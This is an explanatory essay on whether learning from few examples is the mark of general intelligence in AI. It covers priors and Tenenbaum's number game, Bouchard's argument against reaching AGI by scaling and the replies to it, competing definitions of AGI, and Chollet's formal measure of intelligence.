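# Learning from few examples as a test of general intelligence in AI

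## What it means to learn from few examples

Learning from few examples is the ability to pick up a new concept or skill from little data or experience. People do this all the time. A child who has seen one or two pineapples, for example, can usually recognise the next. Machine-learning researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Some of them treat it as the mark of general intelligence. In their view, a system with thousands of skills is not generally intelligent if it needed huge amounts of data to learn each one. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a formal definition of intelligence on that idea. Critics answer that comparisons with people are unfair, because a person comes to any new task with years of experience. Judging this dispute requires knowing roughly how AI systems learn and which quantity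 of data a given claim is about.

### Training, weights and frozen systems

A neural network is a large web of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start out random. During training, the network turns an input into an output, and a program measures how far that output is from the desired one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or word fragment. After enough repetitions, the weights produce useful behaviour, and they hold everything the network has learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

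Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it, mainly because new training changes the same numbers that hold the old knowledge. A network that trains only on new material can abruptly lose what it had learned, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on old and new material together avoids this but is slow and expensive. Transformer points out that hostile users could also easily corrupt a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, gives a commercial reason in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, which is that customers trust a model partly because its behavior stays consistent from day to day.

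Some researchers are trying to remove this restriction. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google Research method in which a model alternates between normal use and an offline "sleep" phase, when it transfers what it learned during use into its long-term weights. It is unclear whether Google will build the method into a product.

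A frozen language model can still pick up a task, because its output depends on the text in front of it as well as on its weights. Suppose a user invents a code that moves the first letter of each word to the end and then adds "ka", so that "table" becomes "abletka" and "river" becomes "iverrka". The user types a few such pairs and then a fresh word. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole text, and the pairs make the correctly coded word a likely continuation. No weight changes. This is in-context learning, and Transformer credits OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, with the first demonstration of it. (What happens inside the network during that computation is a matter for separate experiments.)

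Such learning lasts only while the text is in the model's input. Hernández-Lobato's *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (2026) notes that a conventional model re-reads the supplied material on every request and loses it when the request ends. Chat assistants that seem to remember a user from one week to the next store notes in a separate database and retrieve them when needed. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

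### Three quantities of data

Claims about how much data an AI system needs can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Pretraining data is the data that developers use to train a system from scratch. For example, the AI company DeepMind trained its program DQN from scratch on each of 49 Atari video games, using 200 million frames per game. DQN learned from the screen image and the score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) converts the 200 million frames to about 924 hours of play per game.

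Added-skill data is the data used to teach a trained model a new skill. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Kumar (2025) further trained multilingual models on combinations of Galician, Swahili and Urdu. To limit forgetting, the method trains only small sets of added weights in some of the first and last layers. The added-skill data here includes the Galician text but excludes the multilingual text used to train the original model.

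We can also count the examples within a single task, such as the coded words in the prompt above. When GPT-3 continues a pattern after a handful of worked examples, this count includes only those examples.

GPT-3 looks wasteful next to a person if we count its pretraining data, but it can look about as quick if we count only the examples in its prompt. Both descriptions are accurate because they count different things. The familiar comparison between a teenager's few dozen hours of driving practice and the years of data behind a self-driving car mixes these two counts, since the teenager's hours cover only the added skill of driving, while the car's total includes learning to see the road at all. A model needs few examples in its prompt largely because of what pretraining has already put into its weights. What a learner brings to a new task in this way is called a prior.

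### Why a few examples can be enough

A prior is what a learner assumes or knows about a task before seeing any examples. Without one, examples do little to identify the rule behind them. If the only example of a hidden rule is the number 16, infinitely many rules fit. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) lists a few: square numbers, powers of two, even numbers, numbers ending in 6, "97 and 16", and "odds but also 16". People still narrow the possibilities quickly, and a small experiment from the late 1990s has become the standard way to show how.

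In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum described an experiment called the number game. He showed eight subjects one or more numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfied a hidden rule, and asked how likely each of 30 other numbers was to satisfy it too. After the single example 16, subjects gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that seemed related (8 was rated higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87). After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, although the rule "even numbers" fits those four examples just as well.

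The explanation depends on how probable the examples would be under each rule. If someone draws the examples at random from the *k* numbers that satisfy a rule, each example has a probability of 1/*k*, and a series of *n* examples has a probability of (1/*k*)^*n*, which is the rule's likelihood. A rule that excludes any of the examples has a likelihood of zero.

The numbers from 1 to 100 include 50 even numbers and, starting from 2, six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). Each example is therefore 50/6, or about 8.3, times as likely under the powers-of-two rule as under the even-number rule, and this factor multiplies with each draw.

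| Examples seen | Likelihood of "powers of two" relative to "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 69 to 1 |
| 3 | 579 to 1 |
| 4 | about 4,800 to 1 |

If 1 counts as a power of two, the rule has seven members, and four examples favour it by about 2,600 to 1. A person drawing at random from the even numbers would be very unlikely to draw four powers of two in a row.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds between two rules by the relative likelihood of the examples under each. The prior hardly matters here, because a learner who initially thought "even numbers" ten times more plausible would still end up favouring "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

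The prior matters a great deal against other rival rules, such as "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which Tenenbaum mentions as logically possible. This rule has only four members, exactly the four examples, while "powers of two" has six. By the same arithmetic, the examples are (6/4)^4, or about five, times as probable under the strange rule. The evidence alone therefore favours it, and people reject it only because they find it absurd before seeing any examples. Tenenbaum's model excludes such rules from the start. Its 5,083 candidates are either mathematical rules (odd, even, square, multiples of small numbers) or intervals such as "from 16 to 23". To predict an answer, it averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its probability given the examples.

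With that list, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in the subjects' ratings. A version that ignored a rule's size and checked only whether it fitted accounted for 74%, and one that used only the narrowest fitting rule accounted for 47%. There were only eight subjects, and Tenenbaum chose the list of rules with human intuitions in mind. The result is still good evidence that people weigh the size of a rule roughly as the formula prescribes, but it doesn't explain where people got the list.

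If "powers of two" is missing from the candidates, a learner shown the same four numbers finds that "even numbers" is the best of the mathematical rules left, and accepts 24, 50 and 98. More examples don't correct the mistake, because a rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the next two examples are 4 and 32, both are even, so the learner only becomes surer of a rule that is wrong about 44 numbers out of 100.

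A learner with no preferences at all does even worse, because it learns nothing useful about the numbers it hasn't seen. There are about 10^30 sets of numbers between 1 and 100. If the learner starts out treating them all as equally plausible, then after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 it gives each of the other 96 numbers the same chance of belonging, a little under one half. It rates 87 as just as likely as 4 or 32.

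A system that has seen a great deal of data may still make poor use of a single example. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and compared its answers with existing human answers. After seeing one number, people extended their guesses to nearby numbers and to rules such as "multiples of 5", while o1-mini mostly stayed with the number itself. After four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini drops the prior and picks the rule with the highest likelihood. With a single example, that rule is always "this number and no other", which is consistent with o1-mini's behaviour. The experiment is a weak guide to current systems because o1-mini is old by the field's standards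 and was asked only for yes-or-no answers.

People don't follow the formula exactly either. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the examples shouldn't matter, but for people it does. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes how people who see 30, 31 and 33 in the number game settle on something like "numbers around 30" and keep to it even when the next numbers, 24, 21, 36 and 39, suggest multiples of 3. A distracting second task makes the effect stronger. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), a hybrid that builds on a neural network trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model predicted people's answers better than Tenenbaum's model did.

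### How people became the standard of comparison

The number game was meant as a simplified version of a task children do daily, working out what a word means from a few uses of it. Lake and colleagues cite psychologists' estimates that children learn nine or ten new words a day from the time they begin to speak until the end of high school. A child learns the word "dog" without being shown every kind of dog, or many things that aren't dogs.

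Tenenbaum also ran a version of this in which subjects saw photographs of objects labeled in an invented language ("Here is a blicket") and picked out other blickets from 24 more objects. After one example, they chose cautiously, by resemblance. After three, they settled on the narrowest category that covered all of them, so they took "blicket" to mean dalmatian if they had seen three dalmatians, but dog if they had seen three dogs of different kinds. As with the powers of two, the examples would be an odd coincidence under the broader meaning, since three dalmatians in a row would be unlikely if the word meant "dog".

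Lake and colleagues used observations like these to challenge AI research. At the time, neural networks had just reached or approached human scores in recognising handwritten digits and in many Atari games. Lake and colleagues argued that people and networks with equal scores could still learn in very different ways. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images of each digit, whereas a person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar written character from one example, and can then also draw new versions of it and break it into its strokes.

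The paper's other main case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN trained for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and then 172% of the professional's score, but the best of these was still at 8% after 100 hours of play and close to random after five. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, then matched or beat the professional's score within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The paper also points out that a person can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would need retraining.

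These figures describe systems from 2015 and 2016, and the paper claims less than some later uses of it suggest. Lake and colleagues grant that people learn many things slowly, such as calculus, and that machines already did better than people on material such as financial or weather data. A reviewer of an early draft objected that DQN and the human player weren't doing the same task, since the person had years of relevant experience and the program had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and "that is the secret to their success". They took no position on how much of that head start is inborn and how much is learned in childhood. They proposed that machines would need something like it, including an early grasp of objects and of other people's goals, before they could learn as quickly as people do.

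## The argument that general intelligence requires fast learning

Lake and colleagues treated the gap between human and machine learning as a guide to what AI researchers should build next. Other writers draw a stronger conclusion, that current AI systems are far from general intelligence however many skills they have. The fullest version of this argument comes from Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. The post first carried the title "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

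1. The world keeps changing. Rivals invent new tactics, and nearly every job brings situations that nobody has met before.
2. Having a skill includes being able to adapt it to such changes.
3. Adaptation has to work from little data, because a new situation hasn't yet produced much.
4. Current AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. (Bouchard puts the ratio above 2,500 for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II.)
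5. A large stock of skills, each learned slowly, is therefore not general intelligence.

Bouchard's example of real skill is MaNa, a professional StarCraft II player. If an opponent tries a strategy that nobody has used before, MaNa may lose the first game, or the first five, but he will find an answer as he plays more games.

Bouchard thinks AI systems would learn too slowly to be competent at most human jobs even if they kept learning from new experience as it arrived. In a comment under the post, she explains that she was willing to assume this kind of continual learning. Her objection therefore goes further than the original title, which suggests that the problem is frozen weights.

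### Necessary, sufficient or identical

Fast learning could be necessary for general intelligence, sufficient for it, or identical to it. Bouchard writes that general intelligence either is identical to fast learning from a small amount of data or at least depends on it. Her argument requires only that fast learning be necessary.

Fast learning is clearly not sufficient for general intelligence. Tenenbaum's model of the number game can work out "powers of two" from four examples, but it can do nothing outside that game. A defender could add that the learner must be fast across a wide range of tasks, but would then need to specify which tasks count and how much credit a learner deserves for what it already knew. Chollet's formal measure tries to specify both. It equates intelligence with efficiency at gaining skills, so a child who can do very little but learns quickly could rank above an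 expert who learns slowly, an odd result that Bouchard doesn't have to accept.

General intelligence would not require fast learning if a system could reach the same competence another way. In a world that never changed, for example, a system could learn everything once, however slowly. The argument therefore depends heavily on its premises about change and data.

### Testing the premises

The world does keep changing, but the need for fast learning depends on the pace. If a job changes only once a year and the changes come with written instructions, developers can update even a slow-learning model in time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, notes that some work, such as that of bank tellers and travel agents, was predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. Other jobs, including software engineering, involve daily problems quite unlike anything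 in the training data. Bouchard's premise is true of much human work, but to very different degrees.

The premise about skill fits ordinary speech, but it leaves open how long an adaptation has to last. A person with anterograde amnesia might adjust to an unfamiliar kitchen while cooking a meal and remember nothing about it the next day. Most people would still say she can cook. A language model that works out a new notation from its prompt and loses it when the session ends is a similar case.

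"Fast" learning can mean learning from little data or in little time. AlphaStar's main training took 44 days, far less time than a person needs to become a professional, because it played an enormous number of games in parallel. If a software update changes a game's rules, a system can play the new version millions of times over a few days. This works only where developers have a simulator. A system can't practice meeting a new client or repairing a particular broken machine millions of times, so it has to learn such tasks from little data.

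The comparison with people is the weakest step in the argument. The AlphaStar ratio is based on the data used to train a system from scratch, but the rest of the argument is about a trained system that encounters something new. The conclusion follows only if trained systems also need far more data than people to add or adjust a skill.

The evidence on that is mixed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong that answers Bouchard, points out that a leading language model often picks up a new notation from a single example and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. Patel describes a much slower process for lasting skills. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes, and data suppliers advertise for people to do tasks as specific as turning old documents into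 polished Word files. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

Patel's evidence here consists of job advertisements and general descriptions of training, with no measured ratio. Still, it concerns the amount of data needed to add a skill, which is the right quantity for this argument. It makes it plausible that current systems are poor at gaining lasting new skills from little data. It doesn't show that these systems fail to adapt when the new information fits in a prompt.

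### Five reasons why scaling might not help

The usual reply to Bouchard is that companies can make up for slow learning by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. She gives five reasons why this won't work.

The first is physical. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial, error and reward. On her account, scaling this training up by as much again as companies already have would take a million data centres and five times the world's current annual electricity generation. David Mathers, a commenter who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that nobody knows how much computing AGI would need, and that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. Even if Ord's figures are right and this scaling has to slow down, they don't show that AGI is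 out of reach before then.

Patel has an argument that bears more directly on data. It uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper that predicts a language model's error, *L*, from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to experiments. A larger model reduces only the middle term. With the paper's exponents (*a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28), splitting the computing budget optimally between size and data makes the middle term about 0.82 times as large as the last one.

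If the model were infinitely large, the middle term would vanish, and the last term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. *D* could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times as efficient as these models, so size alone can't close the gap.

However, the formula describes only one way of training, and others use data better. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training on the same text up to four times lowers a model's error almost as much as replacing the repeats with fresh text would. In another method, a model learns to write new documents related to those it already has, and developers then train on both the new and the original documents. In tests, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times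 as much original text. Companies had little reason to use such methods while fresh text was plentiful. These results therefore weaken any claim that the present gap is permanent more than they weaken Bouchard's point about scaling.

Her second reason is that a general intelligence would need to see, and AI systems can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. The same LessWrong post describes a partial counterexample, a 2025 system called Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learned to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, by practising only inside this simulation. When only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This is one game with simple graphics, so Bouchard's problem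 remains open, but researchers have made more progress on it than her wording suggests.

Third, data doesn't exist for many skills. Privacy rules out large collections of psychotherapy sessions, business negotiations happen in private, and there may be no video of someone using an obscure factory tool. Patel's account of paid experts shows that companies can manufacture data for common office tasks, and the industry that does this already earns billions of dollars a year. That approach is much less promising for rare skills or confidential work.

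The fourth reason repeats the main argument that many skills require people to respond to changes in real time, and that stored data can't cover a change that hasn't happened yet.

Fifth, Bouchard argues that language models generalise badly, meaning they cope poorly with anything beyond their training data. She doesn't count it as generalisation when a model can do more because its training covered more. As evidence, she wrote in November 2025 that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, despite their enormous output.

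Mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim outdated. Language models have produced new proofs, some in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Results without a formal proof are less certain because they could contain errors.

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because software can often check an answer, and a model can practise extensively using that feedback. A new proof doesn't show that a model learned anything from few examples, but it counts against Bouchard's view that a system that learns inefficiently cannot do research.

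### What the argument implies about dates

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Later in November 2025, she added an estimate of well under 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. Her argument doesn't entail these numbers. Even if all her premises are true of today's systems, the date depends on when somebody finds a better way for AI to learn and how long it takes to build on it. She says herself that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve the problem of learning from video. That uncertainty is as good a reason to distrust a forecast of under 0.1% as it is to distrust confident forecasts of early AGI.

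Mathers objected that specialists are far less certain than she is. He cited a survey by his institute. The median estimate was a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI systems could surpass the best human minds. His own guess was 2 or 3%, and he thought AGI was probably about 25 years away.

Bouchard then read the survey and found that respondents had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best match for events. That share is an awkward substitute for a probability. She also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Her criticisms weaken the 23% figure but don't support her own.

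### Whether slow learners can still automate work

Patel accepts that AI systems learn very inefficiently but doubts that this matters much for business. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be old before finishing, and could then work on only one project at a time. A trained model can run in many copies, so the company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If it costs $10 million to teach a model one kind of legal filing, and the model then prepares ten million of them, the training adds a dollar to the cost of each.

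*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the same point about jobs, arguing that even if AI systems still need 100 times as much data as people, they could automate work rapidly because an extra copy of a trained model needs only the computing power to run it. People would keep an advantage in work that changes faster than developers can train a model for it, and in work where the data, training and running of a model would cost more than the wages saved.

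This reply works best for skills that many customers need in the same form, but badly for a task that one firm does in its own way or that will be different next month. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

Bouchard can accept most of this. In the comments under her post, she calls it trivially obvious that AI systems short of AGI could earn huge profits, although in the post she predicts that the market value of AI companies will collapse. A system that learns inefficiently could put many people out of work without being generally intelligent in her sense.

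The two writers differ on automating AI research. Patel describes a plan among AI companies to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data, but leaves open whether the plan can succeed. Bouchard thinks this order is wrong, because research changes more than almost any other job and so requires the ability to learn from little data, which AI lacks.

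### Definitions based on performance

Many definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, with no separate requirement for how it learned. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defines it as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Under these definitions, a system that met the standard would be an AGI even if it had needed a million times as much data as a person to learn.

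The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI before anyone examines the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines what six approaches to defining AGI imply about the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the approach looks at | Does the claim hold? |
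|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of depth and breadth of ability | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Nothing, because it rejects the question | No verdict |

One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the table can't be used to judge the abilities of current models. It does show how much the verdict depends on the definition.

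The definition from Hendrycks and his co-authors belongs in the row for human mental abilities. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of those abilities in psychology. Aguilera Briones reports that they found models strong in areas that depend on knowledge but critically weak in others, above all in storing long-term memories. So a definition based on a broad range of abilities can still test for learning, because learning is one of the things an educated adult can do. But it doesn't require the system to have learned its other abilities quickly.

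The dispute has continued since that paper. In 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Others want to abandon the term AGI.

### An alternative that drops the word "general"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that people do not have general intelligence. They say evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook other tasks because they can't do them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary chess software plays far better than he does, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess.

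Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

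They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns new skills. One of their reasons supports Bouchard's side. They argue that a definition based on performance needs an endless list of tests, while one based on learning makes it obvious what to measure.

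The Carlsen example does little to weaken Bouchard's argument. It shows that the limit of human chess skill is low, but her claim is about how much experience people need, and Carlsen learned from far fewer games than any self-taught chess program. If the word "general" is the problem, she could say "as widely adaptable as a person" and keep all her premises.

A more important difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues measure adaptation by its speed, and they welcome methods such as self-play and large-scale practice in simulation. A system that played thousands of years of games in a few weeks could do well on that measure while using data extremely inefficiently. They also mention efficiency under realistic resource limits, but they don't say how to weigh it against time. Nor do they specify which tasks count as useful, and the measure can't be applied until someone decides that.

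### Whether the criterion rests on one kind of puzzle

Bouchard considers nearly all AI benchmarks almost meaningless as evidence of progress towards AGI. Her one possible exception is ARC-AGI, a series of tests by Chollet that began with puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A critic can object that a claim about intelligence in general then depends on one family of puzzles. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a paper called *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* as evidence that even these puzzles favour human assumptions about what people see.

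The criterion applies well beyond puzzles, and Bouchard's own examples include therapists and factory workers. She would rather judge AI by its use in business or in self-driving cars, and suggests that researchers test it on a wide variety of realistic tasks marked by hand. She expects that current systems would score about zero if the test demanded human success rates, but gives no results from such a test. Until someone runs one, her argument relies heavily on ARC-AGI. When systems improve on ARC-AGI, she has to either accept this as progress towards AGI or explain why her one exception no longer counts.

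### How Byrnes and Bouchard draw different conclusions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current systems lack something fundamental. He accepts that the usual comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars is unfair, so he gives the machine a head start too. In his version, a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing program would drive like a person after that. If one could, he says, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

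The LessWrong post disputes this, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried the experiment. The larger version would be too big for the computer in a car, which would explain why no company uses it.

That author first described Byrnes and Bouchard as reaching nearly opposite conclusions from the same observation. Byrnes replied that the two positions sounded compatible to him. The author then changed the sentence to say that they agree about what is missing but disagree about timelines and risk.

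Bouchard reasons that AGI can't be near if nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes takes the brain as evidence that much better algorithms can be found. He guesses that a single graphics card of the kind people buy for video games could both train and run a system with human-level ability. If so, the hardware is already in millions of homes, and very little time might pass between discovering such algorithms and using them. The LessWrong author thinks training would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best such card. The disagreement matters for policy because governments can track large data centres much more easily than home computers.

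*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason why a missing idea might not delay progress for long. Companies have little incentive to try new approaches while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would test existing proposals, and progress would resume after a few months. This argument assumes that one of those proposals works, which Bouchard doubts.

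Byrnes says that people should prepare for the risks of AGI without waiting for a guarantee that it is coming. He compares waiting to leaving a heater next to the curtains because it isn't certain to start a fire. Bouchard supports work against dangers such as asteroids and pandemics, but she is sceptical about research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Such research has to assume something about how a future system will work, and she thinks the science behind that system probably doesn't exist yet. A technique based on the wrong assumptions could even make a harmless system dangerous. Moving a heater away from the curtains clearly makes a fire less likely, but Bouchard objects that nobody can yet say that alignment research makes harm from AI less likely.

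## Chollet's formal measure of intelligence

Comparing how fast two systems learn is hard when they start with different knowledge and get different amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a formula that accounts for both.

Chollet starts by observing that developers can "buy" skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. To illustrate the latter, he describes a program that stores every game situation it has seen along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and plays that move. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game, because developers can generate as many examples of play as they like, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike those examples.

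People treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same level without such abilities. Aguilera Briones considers this argument the best defence of Chollet's approach, since high scores on familiar tasks can't show how a system would handle an unfamiliar one.

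### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet treats intelligence as a property of the system that learns, and skill as a property of the "skill program" it produces. During training, the learner practises a task, receives feedback and revises its skill program. The final version then runs in new situations without the learner's help. For a game-playing neural network, the learner is the training algorithm together with the untrained network, and the skill program is the frozen network after training.

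Using the measure requires choosing a scope, which is the set of tasks on which the comparison is made. Each task *T* in the scope also needs a value, *ω*, for how much skill at it matters, and a skill threshold, *θ*, at which a program counts as having solved it. A curriculum, *C*, is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through in training.

The other three parts are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. All three are amounts of information, which Chollet measures by the length of computer programs.

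### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it in some fixed programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, since they contain no pattern that a shorter program could use.

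Relative complexity, *H*(*s*₁ | *s*₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*₁ when given *s*₂ as input. If *s*₂ is the draft of a novel and *s*₁ is the same draft with one typo corrected, the relative complexity is tiny, although the novel's own complexity is high. Programs are also strings, so relative complexity can measure how much of one program could be derived from another.

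For a given task, let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the final test. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and let IS₀ be the learner before training. Generalisation difficulty is then

*GD* = *H*(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / *H*(Sol)

The difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the learner's initial knowledge and the shortest program that handles the training situations. It is zero if that program also passes the test. Chollet's formula gives the share that the knowledge and program leave unexplained, although his text calls it the share they "explain".

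In an example from Chollet, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for new situations can therefore require keeping information that isn't needed for the training situations alone.

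Priors are the share of the solution that the learner has before training:

*P* = [*H*(Sol) − *H*(Sol | IS₀)] / *H*(Sol)

Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. A system that also stores the history of Rome has almost the same priors for chess as one that doesn't.

Experience adds up the useful information in each step of training:

*E* = (1 / *H*(Sol)) · Σₜ [*H*(Sol | ISₜ) − *H*(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)]

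ISₜ is the learner at step *t*, and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. The bracket measures how much the new data could reduce the part of the solution that is still missing. In a 100-step course, the last 90 steps add nothing to *E* for a learner that absorbs everything it needs in the first 10, but all 100 steps count for a learner that needs the whole course. The same information can count repeatedly if a learner keeps failing to absorb it, so *E* can exceed 1, while *GD* and *P* cannot.

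### The formula and a worked example

The full measure, in the version with a fixed skill threshold, is

*I* = Avg over *T* in scope of { *ω* · *θ* · Σ over *C* of [ Prob(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ] }

The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the learner can reach.

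For example, suppose programs A and B learn an unfamiliar card game, and both reach the threshold of winning 70% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, so the training solution and initial knowledge leave 600 of those bits unaccounted for. B absorbs information slowly and needs much more practice than A.

| | Program A | Program B |
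|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70% | 70% |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Difficulty divided by priors plus experience | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A and B would tie on any ordinary benchmark, but A scores three times as high on this measure. If only half of A's training runs reached the threshold, its score would fall to 0.75.

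Built-in knowledge lowers a score by increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator, because the learner doesn't have to write the part of the solution it already has. *GD* can therefore be no larger than 1 − *P*, and in this example neither program's priors could exceed 0.4. A program that starts with the complete solution has a generalisation difficulty of zero and scores zero, however well it plays.

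### Universal intelligence, an earlier measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used algorithmic complexity to define intelligence, but they based their measure on performance. An agent takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ over *μ* in *E* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

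Here *π* is the agent, and *E* is now the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is another name for algorithmic complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the weighted total. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in which situations scores higher, because it can earn at least some reward in almost any environment.

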